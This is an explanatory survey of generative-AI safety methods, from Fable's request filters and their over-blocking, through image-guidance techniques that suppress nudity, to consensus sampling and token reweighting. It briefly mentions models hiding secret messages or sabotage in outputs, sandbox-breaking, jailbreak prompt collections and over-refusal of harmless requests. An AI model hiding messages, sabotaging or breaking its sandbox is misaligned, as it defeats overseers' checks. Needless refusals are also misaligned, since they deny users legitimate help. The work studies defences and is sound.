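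When a Fable filter triggers, the user gets an answer from a weaker model instead of a refusal. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Opus 4.8 answers the blocked cybersecurity requests and Opus 5 the biology ones. A user whose harmless request is blocked therefore loses the difference in capability between the two models. In one security test, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published software vulnerabilities, while Opus 5.5 without its safeguards found 81.3%. The gap for a blocked Fable user is probably wider, because Opus 4.8 is older than Opus 5.5.

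When the first pair launched in June 2026, Anthropic said the filters triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The Interconnects newsletter post *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company as saying that Fable performed effectively the same as Mythos in the remaining sessions, which is the practical benefit of leaving passed outputs untouched. The 5% figure is hard to compare with the 0.05% above because a session contains many requests. If each request independently had a 0.1% chance of triggering a filter, about 5% of 50-request sessions would contain at least one block.

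An average over all users also doesn't show which users the filters affect most. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Anthropic chose this because its tests suggested that the model could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon, and the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months. As a precaution, the filter also blocked a "safety margin" of content that was very likely harmless. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, then retrained the classifier. Biology blocks fell by about 85%, which mostly benefited students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions.

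Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so Anthropic said that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research. These blocks don't count as errors, because the company's system card for Fable 5.1 (the report on a model's tests that accompanies a release) defines false positives as uses that the classifier is not intended to block. A vaccine researcher whose legitimate request goes to a weaker model would surely call that a false alarm. A published false alarm rate therefore depends on what the company intends to block as well as on how accurately the classifier identifies it.

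Security researchers had similar complaints. *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, reports their frustration that Fable 5 blocked routine work such as analysing code, which they blamed on keyword filters. Interconnects also noted that examples of blocked biology and security requests were spreading online and that the filters seemed quite sensitive. These reports show that the problem exists but not how common it is, since people rarely post about requests that went through.

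Anthropic's account of Fable 5.1 partly supports the complaints. The company chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity because the model had become more capable, and it expected to keep blocking some harmless requests. Pogorelec reports that version 5.2 produced about 55% fewer blocks than 5.1 in early testing, with drops of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. If those two fields account for nearly all blocks, roughly three quarters of the blocks under 5.1 concerned cybersecurity.

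A fall in blocks could mean that the classifier improved or just that the threshold became more lenient. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, which would mean the classifier improved. To confirm this, outsiders would need detection rates for both versions on the same harmful requests.

### Stopping an image before it is finished

Image services usually check the prompt or the finished picture. *FLOWGUARD* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) checks the picture while it forms. Most current image generators remove noise from a compressed version of the picture, called a latent, and a large decoder network turns the result into pixels at the end. Running that decoder at every step would be slow, so FlowGuard replaces it with a linear map *Wz* + *b*, where *z* is the latent and the developers fit *W* and *b* to imitate the real decoder. About 100 example pairs are enough to produce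 recognisable sketches of 128 × 128 pixels.

FlowGuard then blurs the sketch to remove fine-grained noise, and a classifier computes the probability that the picture will be unsafe. If this probability reaches the threshold, normally 0.5, generation stops. Otherwise it continues unchanged. The developers trained the classifier on nearly finished pictures first and moved gradually to noisier ones. A new image generator needs only its own linear map, so one classifier can work with many generators.

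At step 20 of 50, FlowGuard caught 94% of the unsafe images from PixArt, a generator included in its training, but only 65% of those from Stable Diffusion 3.5, which was not. Across nine generators, between 82.5% and 91.7% of its alarms were correct on test sets in which about half the images were unsafe. For Stable Diffusion 3, the published accuracy implies that FlowGuard also stops about 8% of acceptable images. At that rate, a service where 1 image in 100 is unsafe would stop nine acceptable images for each unsafe one it caught.

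A second knob is the denoising step at which the check runs. F1, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms (1 is perfect), rose from 0.75 at the earliest steps to 0.95 at the end, so checking later gives better decisions but saves less work. Stopping at step 20 avoids 60% of the denoising. Yang and colleagues also report that decoding time fell from 8.1 to 0.2 seconds and peak memory by over 97%, but they are comparing against running the full decoder on unfinished images, which a filter that waits for the finished image doesn't need to do either. Checking early saves no denoising on images that pass, so a service that stops 1% of its images at step 20 would cut its total denoising by only 0.6%.

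### Accepting only what several models agree on

All of these filters need a classifier that can recognise harm. Some harms may be impossible to recognise from the output, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary-looking picture or a deliberate flaw buried in a long program. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, propose a method that never inspects the output for harm. It takes *k* models and assumes that at least *s* of them are safe, without knowing which. Each round picks a model at random, draws an output *y* from it, and computes the probability of *y* under all *k* models. The system accepts *y* with probability

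$$a(y) = \frac{\text{average of the } s \text{ smallest probabilities}}{\text{average of all } k \text{ probabilities}}$$

If no output passes within *R* rounds, the system abstains.

With three models, two of them safe, an output with probabilities 0.010, 0.012 and 0.014 has an acceptance probability of 0.011/0.012, or 92%. If the third model instead gives the output a probability of 0.5, because that model is biased toward inserting something specific, the acceptance probability falls to 6%.

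The method guarantees that the chance of an unsafe output is at most *R* times the average for the *s* safest models. In any one round, the probability of drawing *y* and accepting it is the average of the *s* smallest probabilities, because the denominator of *a*(*y*) cancels. This average cannot exceed the average over the safe models, and adding up *R* rounds gives the factor *R*. The argument works for any definition of "unsafe", including one that nobody has written down. The guarantee is most useful for harms that safe models almost never produce. With *R* = 10, an average risk of one in a million gives a bound of one in 100,000, but an average risk of 10% gives a bound of 100%, which offers no protection.

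The price is abstention. Kalai and colleagues tested the method on 30 image prompts with three sources, one of which hid a fictitious credit card number in its pictures. Picking a source at random would return such a picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling never did:

| *R* | Abstentions | Pictures with a hidden number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 0% |
| 2 | 23% | 0% |
| 3 | 10% | 0% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% |

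With only 30 prompts, these zeros are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 12%. The test was also easy, since the two honest sources were the same model and the dishonest source gave zero probability to every picture but its own.

Independently built models agree much less. The overlap of two safe models is the sum, over all outputs, of the smaller of their two probabilities. With three models, two of them safe, and an overlap of 0.2, the abstention rate after *R* rounds is at most 0.9 to the power *R*. Guaranteeing fewer than 10% abstentions then takes 22 rounds, which also multiplies the permitted risk by 22. The overlap can shrink exponentially with text length, in which case the system would abstain almost every time on long texts.

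Unlike an ordinary filter, consensus sampling also changes which acceptable outputs appear. It rarely passes an excellent answer that only one model would give, because it cannot distinguish that answer from sabotage. These problems are smaller when the range of possible answers is narrow, as with yes-or-no decisions or chemical formulas.

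## Guiding image generation away from unwanted content

A filter can only withhold a picture, while guidance changes what the model generates. It corrects the noise prediction at each denoising step, so a request that would have produced a nude can produce a clothed person instead. The size of the correction is the knob that users can adjust. Guidance can also alter pictures that would have contained nothing unwanted, and much of the research since 2022 has tried to prevent this.

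### Subtracting a second prediction

Most image generators use classifier-free guidance to follow a prompt. This method amplifies the difference between the noise predictions for the prompt, *ε*(*zₜ*, *c*), and for an empty prompt, *ε*(*zₜ*, ∅), by a guidance scale *ω*, which is often 7.5 in Stable Diffusion.

Writing an exclusion into the prompt itself works badly, because the network that encodes the text handles negation poorly. Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models*, give the example of a gentleman "without a mustache", whom Stable Diffusion almost always draws with one. Users therefore type the unwanted thing into a separate box, as a negative prompt *n*. The sampler makes another prediction for *n* and subtracts what *n* adds:

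$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon(z_t, c) - w\,[\epsilon(z_t, n) - \epsilon(z_t, \varnothing)]$$

Here *w* is the suppression strength. A common variant of classifier-free guidance replaces the empty prompt with *n*. With the ordinary guidance scale *ω* set to 7.5, the result is 7.5 *ε*(*zₜ*, *c*) − 6.5 *ε*(*zₜ*, *n*), so suppression has no separate setting and grows with *ω*.

### Why a constant push reaches harmless pictures

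Let *p*(*n* | *x*) be the probability that a picture *x* shows the unwanted concept. Koulischer and colleagues show that a fixed *w* corresponds to a target distribution proportional to *p*(*x*)/*p*(*n* | *x*)^*w*. If *w* = 1 and two harmless pictures have a 1% and a 0.01% chance of showing the concept, the formula multiplies their probabilities by 100 and 10,000, favouring the second picture a hundredfold for no useful reason. The ideal target from the earlier calculation, the base model conditioned on acceptable outputs, is proportional to *p*(*x*)(1 − *p*(*n* | *x*)). It multiplies the same probabilities by 0.99 and 0.9999, so it barely favours either picture.

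The push away from the negative prompt can also be strongest when it isn't needed. Suppose the negative prompt is "cat" and the picture taking shape is a truck. A model of cat images alone predicts the noise in a half-formed truck very badly, while the general model predicts it well. Because the two predictions differ widely, the sampler subtracts a large correction from a picture with no cat in it.

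In *Signed Rectified Flow*, Liao, Su and colleagues (2026) tested constant guidance on two-dimensional distributions, where the right answer is known. Weak guidance left samples near the unwanted clusters, and strong guidance pushed samples into regions where the wanted distribution has almost no probability. Koulischer and colleagues found a complete failure in one dimension, but caution that it may be less severe for real images, which have thousands of dimensions.

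A negative prompt can alter generated images even when the unwanted content was unlikely to appear. Koulischer and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 2 for an English breakfast and gave the view of a skyline as the negative prompt. The pictures still showed an English breakfast, but they changed needlessly, even in details such as a tea cup in one corner, and may also have become less varied. *SafeCFG* (2024) likewise argues that applying equal guidance strength to clean and unwanted concepts degrades clean images.

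### Safe Latent Diffusion

Safe Latent Diffusion, which Schramowski and colleagues published in 2022, was an early attempt to confine the push to the parts of a picture that need it. Each denoising step goes as follows:

1. The network makes three predictions: for the user's prompt *c*, for the empty prompt, and for a fixed safety prompt *S*. The safety prompt is a list of 20 terms, including violence, nudity, blood and drug use.
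2. For every number in the latent (the compressed picture), the sampler computes the difference *d* = *ε*(*zₜ*, *c*) − *ε*(*zₜ*, *S*). If *d* is below a threshold *θ*, guidance acts on that element. Otherwise it stays off there.
3. Where guidance acts, its strength *μ* is *s*|*d*|, capped at 1, where *s* is the safety scale.
4. The sampler adds momentum, a running average *ν* of earlier corrections, so that elements pushed repeatedly in one direction move faster.
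5. During a warm-up of *δ* steps, the sampler builds up momentum but applies no correction, so the layout of the picture forms undisturbed.

In formulas, with *m* as the momentum scale and *β* as the rate at which old corrections persist:

$$\gamma_t = \mu\,[\epsilon(z_t, S) - \epsilon(z_t, \varnothing)] + m\,\nu_t, \qquad \nu_{t+1} = \beta\,\nu_t + (1-\beta)\,\gamma_t$$

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon(z_t, \varnothing) + \omega\,[\epsilon(z_t, c) - \epsilon(z_t, \varnothing) - \gamma_t]$$

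(The original paper prints a maximum where step 3 has a cap, but its text describes clipping, and Yu and Moon (2025), in *SP-Guard*, write the formula with a minimum.)

Schramowski and colleagues recommend four settings for a run of about 50 steps:

| Setting | Warm-up *δ* | Scale *s* | Threshold *θ* | Momentum *m* | Persistence *β* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
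| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Max | 0 | 5,000 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The scale has a limited effect, despite its large values. An element reaches the cap once |*d*| exceeds 0.005 at *s* = 200, or 0.0002 at *s* = 5,000, while noise values are typically around 1. The mask is therefore close to an on-off switch, and its coverage depends mostly on the threshold, which is why Schramowski and colleagues call the threshold the most vital parameter. Momentum also has a limited effect. If an element receives the same push at every step, *m* = 0.5 eventually doubles it. At Max, nearly every element passes the threshold from the first step, so the method often behaves much like an ordinary negative prompt.

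Yu and Moon trace two weaknesses to this design. The cap limits how strongly the method can steer away from a very unsafe prompt, and the mask spreads over regions unrelated to the unsafe content. The strength *s*|*d*| also grows as the user's prediction and the unsafe one move apart, although it should be greatest where they are similar.

The settings produce visibly different pictures. Weak usually removes superficial blood splatters but may leave nudity in an oil painting. Medium tends to cover a nude figure with something like a bikini, while Strong and Max add progressively more clothing, such as a dress.

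### What Safe Latent Diffusion cost in 2022

Schramowski and colleagues measured the unsafe rate on the 4,703 I2P prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.4, and FID on 30,000 ordinary COCO captions. They also showed paid raters pairs of pictures, one guided and one not, for the general-purpose prompts of a collection called DrawBench. The last two columns give the share of judgements in which the guided picture was as good or better:

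| Setting | Unsafe rate | FID | Picture quality | Match to prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 39% | 14.43 | – | – |
| Weak | 29% | 15.81 | 63.7% | 60.9% |
| Medium | 19% | 16.90 | 62.4% | 59.5% |
| Strong | 13% | 18.28 | 63.1% | 59.6% |
| Max | 9% | 18.76 | 63.6% | 60.6% |

A plain negative prompt reached 18%, about the same as Medium. Without an FID for the negative prompt, we can't tell whether the mask allowed suppression with less loss of image quality.

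FID and the human ratings seem to conflict. FID rose by 30% from no guidance to Max, while Schramowski and colleagues conclude from the ratings that users slightly prefer the guided pictures. But raters could choose picture A, picture B, or indifferent, so random answers would have rated the guided picture "as good or better" 67% of the time. The actual figure was 60% to 64%, which means that raters preferred the unguided picture in 36% to 40% of cases. Whether they preferred the guided one more often depends on how often they were indifferent.

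The disagreement may also be real, because the two measures capture different things. As the setting rose, raters went from having no preference towards preferring the guided pictures. Schramowski and colleagues suspect this was because the pictures became more cheerful, with happy pets for example. Happier pets may please raters but still make the set of pictures less like ordinary photographs, which is a loss of fidelity and raises FID.

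The lowest unsafe rates are uncertain. Schramowski and colleagues put the detector's false alarm rate at roughly the rate measured for Max, and assume that most of the pictures flagged at that setting were acceptable. If the detector wrongly flagged 9% of acceptable pictures and missed no unsafe ones, the true rates would be 33%, 22%, 11%, 4% and 0%, from top to bottom of the table. If it also missed some, as such detectors do, Max would still produce some unsafe pictures. NudeNet counted only exposed genitalia here, which is a lenient standard.

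The method's effect also varies between prompts, which an average doesn't show. In a set of 25 I2P prompts, the worst can be expected to produce flagged images 96% of the time without guidance and still 60% of the time at Max, though false alarms inflate both figures. Yu and Moon likewise found that Medium was enough for some prompts, while others stayed unsafe even at Max. When they re-measured all four settings, Max worsened FID much more than it had in the 2022 measurements.

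A separate test used prompts of the form "Japanese body" for 50 countries. Stable Diffusion generated nude images for more than 75% of the Japanese prompts, compared with an average of 35% across countries. The Strong setting reduced these figures to 12% and 9.25%. Guidance made the bias much smaller but did not remove it, since the countries with the most nudity before guidance still tended to have the most afterwards (rank correlation 0.52).

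### Scaling the push to the evidence

Koulischer and colleagues derive the right strength from the ideal target *p*(*x*)(1 − *p*(*n* | *x*)). Taking the logarithm and differentiating gives

$$\nabla \ln(1 - p(n \mid x)) = -\frac{p(n \mid x)}{1 - p(n \mid x)}\, \nabla \ln p(n \mid x)$$

so the fixed *w* becomes a multiple of the odds that the concept is present. In their method, Dynamic Negative Guidance, the prediction is

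$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon(z_t, c) - \lambda_0\,\frac{p}{1-p}\,[\epsilon(z_t, n) - \epsilon(z_t, c)]$$

where *p* is the current estimate of that probability and *λ*₀ is the remaining knob. With *λ*₀ = 1, the weight is 0.01 when *p* is 1%, 1 when *p* is 50%, and 99 when *p* is 99%.

The sampler can estimate *p* without a separate detector. It starts from a low guess, and each denoising step then tests two forecasts of the next noisy picture: *a*, which assumes nothing about the concept, and *b*, which assumes that the concept is present. If the sampler lands at *z*, the estimate changes by

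$$\Delta \ln p = \frac{\lVert z - a \rVert^2 - \lVert z - b \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

where *σ*² is the variance of the noise in that step. Landing closer to *b* raises *p*. In practice Koulischer and colleagues shrink these changes, add a small upward bias and keep *p* between fixed limits, because the raw estimate is unstable.

The best evidence for Dynamic Negative Guidance comes from CIFAR10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. The researchers removed one class at a time by guiding a general model away from a second model trained only on that class. They varied the guidance scale to measure the trade-off between removing the class and keeping image quality. Where few forbidden pictures remained, Dynamic Negative Guidance had a lower (better) FID than constant negative prompting or Safe Latent Diffusion for all four classes tested, and it kept the other classes more evenly represented.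 In the breakfast test, it left the pictures almost unchanged when the negative prompt was a skyline, but removed the egg when the negative prompt was "an egg". That test covered only five prompts and used no detector to confirm the removals.

Text prompts are harder than ten fixed classes, as Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Concept Removal Guidance*. "Everything except nudity" is not a class that a model has learned, so the estimate of *p* tends to stay in the middle. And when *p* is near 1 the odds become very sensitive: an estimate of 99% instead of 98% doubles the push. Their method replaces the probability with a presence score, built from

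$$\lVert \epsilon(z_t, c) - \epsilon(z_t, \varnothing) \rVert^2 - \lVert \epsilon(z_t, c) - \epsilon(z_t, n) \rVert^2$$

This is large when the user's prompt moves the prediction far from the unprompted one and close to the unwanted one. The score *P* averages this quantity over the steps so far and adds a forecast for the finished picture, with weight *k*. If *P* is at or below a threshold *τ*, the sampler changes nothing. Above the threshold it uses

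$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon(z_t, c) - \lambda_0\,\frac{P - \tau}{k\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2}\,\Delta, \qquad \Delta = \epsilon(z_t, n) - \epsilon(z_t, \varnothing)$$

With *λ*₀ = 1, this is the smallest change to the prediction that brings *P* down to *τ*. Choi and colleagues set *λ*₀ higher because a higher value withstands attacks better.

They tested nudity removal on prompts that other researchers had built to defeat safety measures, including the collections P4D and MMA-Diffusion. They measured FID against the base model's own pictures for ordinary COCO captions:

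| Base model and method | Unsafe rate, P4D | Unsafe rate, MMA-Diffusion | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 85.4% | 94.9% | – | 31.10 |
| Negative prompt | 33.8% | 45.3% | 51.7 | 30.49 |
| Dynamic Negative Guidance | 22.5% | 13.9% | 56.0 | 30.79 |
| Concept Removal Guidance | 2.6% | 16.4% | 36.1 | 30.85 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 67.5% | 48.6% | – | 31.90 |
| Negative prompt | 13.9% | 9.0% | 35.8 | 31.72 |
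| Dynamic Negative Guidance | 13.2% | 2.4% | 34.1 | 31.78 |
| Concept Removal Guidance | 6.0% | 2.4% | 35.5 | 31.78 |

On the older model, Concept Removal Guidance is much better than a negative prompt in both safety and fidelity. On Stable Diffusion 3, it is safer but has about the same fidelity. The same is true on SDXL, another newer model, where both methods have an FID of 44.8. The adaptive threshold therefore clearly helps against attacks, but its benefit to ordinary pictures depends on the model and the sampler. With a sampler that adds no fresh noise between steps, the FID of Concept Removal Guidance on Stable Diffusion 1.4 fell to 17.6, compared with 45.5 for a negative prompt.

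Dynamic Negative Guidance changed ordinary images on Stable Diffusion 1.4 slightly more than the constant-strength guidance it was designed to improve on. This fits Choi and colleagues' argument that the method's probability estimate is unreliable for text prompts, although they were testing a competitor to their own method. They also varied both of their own method's knobs and report a better trade-off between CLIP score and unsafe rate than either rival achieved.

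Removing an artist's style gives a more direct test of selectivity. Thirty people looked at pictures from each method and named the painter:

| Method | Van Gogh recognised (lower is better) | Four other painters recognised (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 84% | 80% |
| Negative prompt | 38% | 82% |
| Dynamic Negative Guidance | 30% | 72% |
| Concept Removal Guidance | 26% | 82% |

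Concept Removal Guidance did not reduce these viewers' recognition of the other painters. GPT-4o did the same task, and its recognition fell from 90% to 78% with Concept Removal Guidance and to 74% with a negative prompt. Concept Removal Guidance can suppress only what the operator names, because its score measures the presence of the negative prompt's concept, not harm.

### Defining the unwanted content by examples

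Some content is easier to show than to describe. Safe denoisers, which Mingyu Kim, Mi Jung Park and colleagues introduced in 2025, start from a split of the training data into a large safe set and a small unsafe set, as *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026) explains. A denoiser's best guess at the clean picture is an average over all training pictures, weighted by how likely each is to have produced the current noisy one. If *u* is the share of that weight that falls on unsafe pictures, the ordinary guess *D* is a mixture:

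$$D = (1-u)\,D_{\text{safe}} + u\,D_{\text{unsafe}}$$

Solving for the safe guess gives

$$D_{\text{safe}} = D + \frac{u}{1-u}\,(D - D_{\text{unsafe}})$$

As in Dynamic Negative Guidance, the correction is a subtraction weighted by the odds, but a set of unsafe pictures replaces the negative prompt. When the noisy picture resembles nothing in that set, *u* is close to zero and the guess stays as it was. With exact odds, the method would sample only from the safe data. But *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) points out that computing their denominator requires a sum over nearly the whole training set at every denoising step, so any usable version has to approximate it. The method would probably also miss an unsafe picture unlike any in the set.

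Liao and colleagues derive a related rule for flow models, which predict a direction of travel from noise to picture instead of the noise itself. Their target is (1 + *α*)*π*⁺ − *απ*⁻, where *π*⁺ is the wanted distribution, *π*⁻ the unwanted one and *α* the knob. With *r* = *π*⁻/*π*⁺, the strength of guidance at each point is

$$\frac{\alpha r}{(1+\alpha) - \alpha r}$$

At *α* = 1, the strength is 0.05 for *r* = 0.1, 1 for *r* = 1 and 9 for *r* = 1.8. It grows without limit as *r* approaches 2, which creates a barrier around the region where unwanted content dominates. Liao and colleagues prove that, under regularity conditions, exact trajectories almost never cross this barrier. Real samplers take finite steps and must cap the strength, so the guarantee holds only approximately for them.

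Liao and colleagues compared their method with a safe denoiser on Stable Diffusion 3.5, using prompts built to elicit nudity. The toxicity rate was 0.180 for the base model, 0.157 with the safe denoiser and 0.125 with their method. CLIP and aesthetic scores on ordinary captions stayed close to the base model's. The share of successful attacks fell from 15.19% to 6.33% with their method, but these percentages match 12 and 5 successes in 79 attempts, so the difference may come from very few images. All the methods ran on the same model, which the researchers had already fine-tuned on safe outputs, but theirs also used a second set of added weights trained on unsafe outputs.

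A test of suppressing copies of the model's training pictures gives a clearer comparison. Liao and colleagues' method protected against close copies nearly as well as a rival called SPELL, but its FID was 2.03 and SPELL's was 7.41 (lower is better). Much of the loss in image quality can therefore come from the method rather than from suppression itself.

### Choosing the steps and the regions

Early denoising steps set an image's layout and later ones fill in detail, so what guidance can change depends on when it is applied. Koulischer and colleagues found that guidance changed images more the earlier it began. To limit such changes, Safe Latent Diffusion delays its guidance in every setting except Max.

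Safety-Guided Flow, a 2026 method by Mingyu Kim, Young-Heon Kim and Mijung Park, does the opposite and guides early. According to *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (2026), the method's original setup guides only while time *t* is between 0.8 and 1, where 1 is pure noise and 0 is the finished picture. In a run of 50 equal steps, those are the first 10, the same steps that the Medium setting of Safe Latent Diffusion skips. Each choice has a plausible rationale. Late guidance keeps the composition but has to remove a nude that has already taken shape. Early guidance can lead to a different scene from the start, which the model then finishes unguided.

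A fixed guidance window fails when the sampler takes few steps. Some fast generators take only four, and none of those steps falls within Safety-Guided Flow's window. To make the method work in that case, *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* applies guidance throughout the run and retunes its strength, but this removes the window, which was meant to protect fidelity.

Restricting guidance to part of the picture avoids some of this conflict. *Detect-and-Guide* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) finds that part using the network's cross-attention maps, which record how strongly each region of the picture responds to each word. The map for "nude person" also highlighted the background and a cat, presumably because cats wear no clothes. Li and colleagues therefore adjusted the words' internal vectors on eight pictures, five unsafe and three safe, until the maps covered only exposed human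 bodies. Guidance then acts only inside the detected region, so it can start early without shifting the whole scene. Its strength depends on the region's size and the confidence of the detection.

Yu and Moon's SP-Guard combines both ideas. For the first 10 steps, it only measures how closely the prompt's direction aligns with each unsafe concept. It then applies strong guidance, scaled by that score, to the elements where the unsafe concept has the largest effect. In later steps it weakens the guidance to avoid visual artifacts. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) also adjusts its intervention to the state of the image during sampling.

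### Can safety and quality rise together?

Azam, Rahmani and Akhtar (2026), in *Introspective Attention Modulation for Safe Text-to-Image Generation*, claim that their method improves safety and quality at once. It changes attention, the part of the network that sets how much each patch of the picture draws on each word and on other patches. Beforehand, a simple classifier learns which attention patterns *W* accompany unsafe pictures. At each denoising step the method reads the current attention *Φ* and looks for a replacement *φ* that minimises

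$$\lVert \varphi - \Phi_{\text{safe}} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\langle \varphi, W \rangle + \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\varphi \,\|\, \Phi)$$

The first term keeps *φ* near a safe reference, the second penalises unsafe patterns, and the third limits the change. The network then repeats its prediction with *φ* in place. The base model was FLUX.1-dev, a recent flow model, with a LoRA (a small set of added weights) trained to produce explicit pictures. SneakyPrompts is another collection of attacks:

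| Measure | I2P | SneakyPrompts | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity found by NudeNet | 56.3% → 39.6% | 81.5% → 70.5% | – |
| Unsafe according to Qwen-VL | 8.1% → 1.7% | 60% → 48% | – |
| CLIP score | 30.52 → 30.82 | 29.85 → 30.15 | 30.98 → 31.01 |

Safety improves, but NudeNet still detects nudity in two-fifths of the I2P images. The claim about quality is based only on CLIP score, without FID or human ratings, and CLIP score can rise even when people see the quality fall.

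The larger CLIP gains, of 0.30, are on risky prompts. Many I2P prompts never ask for nudity, but the LoRA may have added it anyway. Removing it would bring the image closer to the prompt, so the gain could come simply from undoing the LoRA's damage, and it is little evidence of how a model without a LoRA would perform.

Only the COCO column concerns ordinary pictures, and the CLIP score there rises by just 0.03. Azam and colleagues write that their method has the highest text-image alignment on all benchmarks, but UCE, a weight-editing method, scores 31.03 on COCO. In another of their tests, CLIP scores have a spread of about 1.9 around the average, so a difference of 0.03 is probably noise. Even a larger rise can mean little. In Choi and colleagues' results, two fine-tuning methods, ESD and CA, scored 31.39 and 31.60 against the base model's 31.10, yet their pictures were further from the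 base model's, with FIDs of 53 and 56, than those made with a negative prompt.

Azam and colleagues also tried three strengths. NudeNet's rate on I2P fell from 53.3% at Light to 45.5% at Moderate and 39.6% at Strong, while the CLIP score stayed nearly constant at 31.00, 30.99 and 31.01. The CLIP score would stay flat if suppression didn't harm ordinary pictures, but also if it made them blander in ways that CLIP doesn't measure. FID against the base model's own COCO pictures, or paired human ratings of them, could distinguish these cases. Ideal suppression would leave pictures from ordinary prompts unchanged, so the best possible result there is no loss, and the COCO scores are consistent with that.

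## Instructions and token reweighting in language models

In a language model, the counterpart of guidance is shifting the probabilities of the next token. Developers can do this without editing the network's weights or internal signals. They can add safety instructions to the prompt, which shifts the probabilities indirectly, or recalculate the probabilities just before the sampler draws a token.

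### How strongly an instruction acts

There is no obvious way to adjust the strength of an instruction, so developers usually change its wording by trial and error. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026) looked for a more systematic method in *The Safety Operator*. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, and a one-sentence instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless and to refuse dangerous requests. Adding the instruction reduced the share of harmful requests the model complied with from 26.5% to 13.8%, but increased the share of harmless requests it refused from 11.6% to 19.6%.

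To measure an instruction's influence, they look at the vector that enters one of the network's layers at the last token of the user's request. Call it *a* when the model reads the request alone and *a′* when the instruction comes first. The "safety operator" is a matrix that turns one into the other:

$$S = I + \frac{(a' - a)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a \rVert^2}, \qquad S a = a'$$

This matrix stretches space along a single direction, by a factor called its eigenvalue:

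$$\lambda = \frac{a' \cdot a}{\lVert a \rVert^2} = \frac{\lVert a' \rVert}{\lVert a \rVert}\cos\theta$$

where *θ* is the angle between the two vectors. A value of 1 means no stretching. It doesn't strictly mean no influence, because *a′* could also differ from *a* at right angles, which λ ignores. Dherin and colleagues report that the two vectors stay closely aligned in practice.

They then optimise the instruction to minimise

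$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}[\lambda^2] + \rho\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}[(1-\lambda^2)^2]$$

The first term amplifies the instruction on harmful requests, and the second suppresses it on harmless ones. Increasing λ from 1 to 1.2 on harmful requests lowers the loss by 0.44, while the same increase on harmless requests raises it by 0.19*ρ*. At *ρ* = 10, that rise in loss is more than four times the reduction.

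Dherin and colleagues tried 16 values of *ρ* from 0 to 5,000. At 5 or below, training pushed the unsafe rate under 2% and over-refusal above 50%. At 1,000 or above, the model stayed close to where the original instruction had put it. Some checkpoints in between beat the original on both measures:

| Instruction | Unsafe rate | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5% | 11.6% |
| Hand-written | 13.8% | 19.6% |
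| Hand-written, plus a readable suffix before optimisation | 10.1% | 25.6% |
| The same, after optimising the suffix (*ρ* = 350) | 10.9% | 18.8% |
| Hand-written, plus an optimised suffix of arbitrary tokens (*ρ* = 5) | 11.0% | 16.0% |
| Whole instruction optimised as vectors, not words (*ρ* = 10) | 10.0% | 15.6% |

The two readable suffixes make the best comparison because their unsafe rates nearly match. Between them, optimisation reduced over-refusal by about seven points, although the estimate is noisy. The last row has the lowest over-refusal rate of the optimised versions, but its instruction doesn't correspond to words, so nobody can type it into a chat window. With that instruction, the model still refuses four points more harmless requests than it does with no instruction.

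These gains are small for a test of 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, where four points means about four requests. The published confidence intervals for the last row exclude zero, but they reflect only the variation across five repeated answers to the same requests, and the table shows the strongest of several candidates. Dherin and colleagues tested only the 1B and 4B versions of Gemma 3, and no version of the optimised instruction carried over consistently to other benchmarks.

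Instructions can also make a model less accurate on questions unrelated to safety. *Beyond a Global Norm* (Diaconescu, Slănină and colleagues, 2026) compared seven ways of matching Llama 3.1 8B's replies to individual users' tolerance for toxic language. It measured the gap in toxicity score between the model's reply and the reply the user had preferred. A safety instruction with three examples closed 47% of the gap, more than any other method, but it also led to the lowest accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

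### Reweighting the next token

Reweighting does have a dial. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, run two extra language models alongside the base model *p*: an "expert" *p*⁺ trained on acceptable text and an "anti-expert" *p*⁻ trained on toxic text. At each step they compute

$$\ln q(y) = \ln p(y) + \alpha\,[\ln p^{+}(y) - \ln p^{-}(y)] + \text{constant}$$

which multiplies each token's probability by (*p*⁺/*p*⁻)^*α* and rescales. The suppression strength is *α*.

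Suppose the text so far is "My neighbour is a" and only three tokens can follow. With invented numbers:

| Token | Base | Expert | Anti-expert | *α* = 1 | *α* = 3 | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| idiot | 20% | 5% | 50% | 1.2% | 0.003% | 0% |
| plumber | 40% | 45% | 30% | 37% | 18% | 50% |
| teacher | 40% | 50% | 20% | 62% | 82% | 50% |

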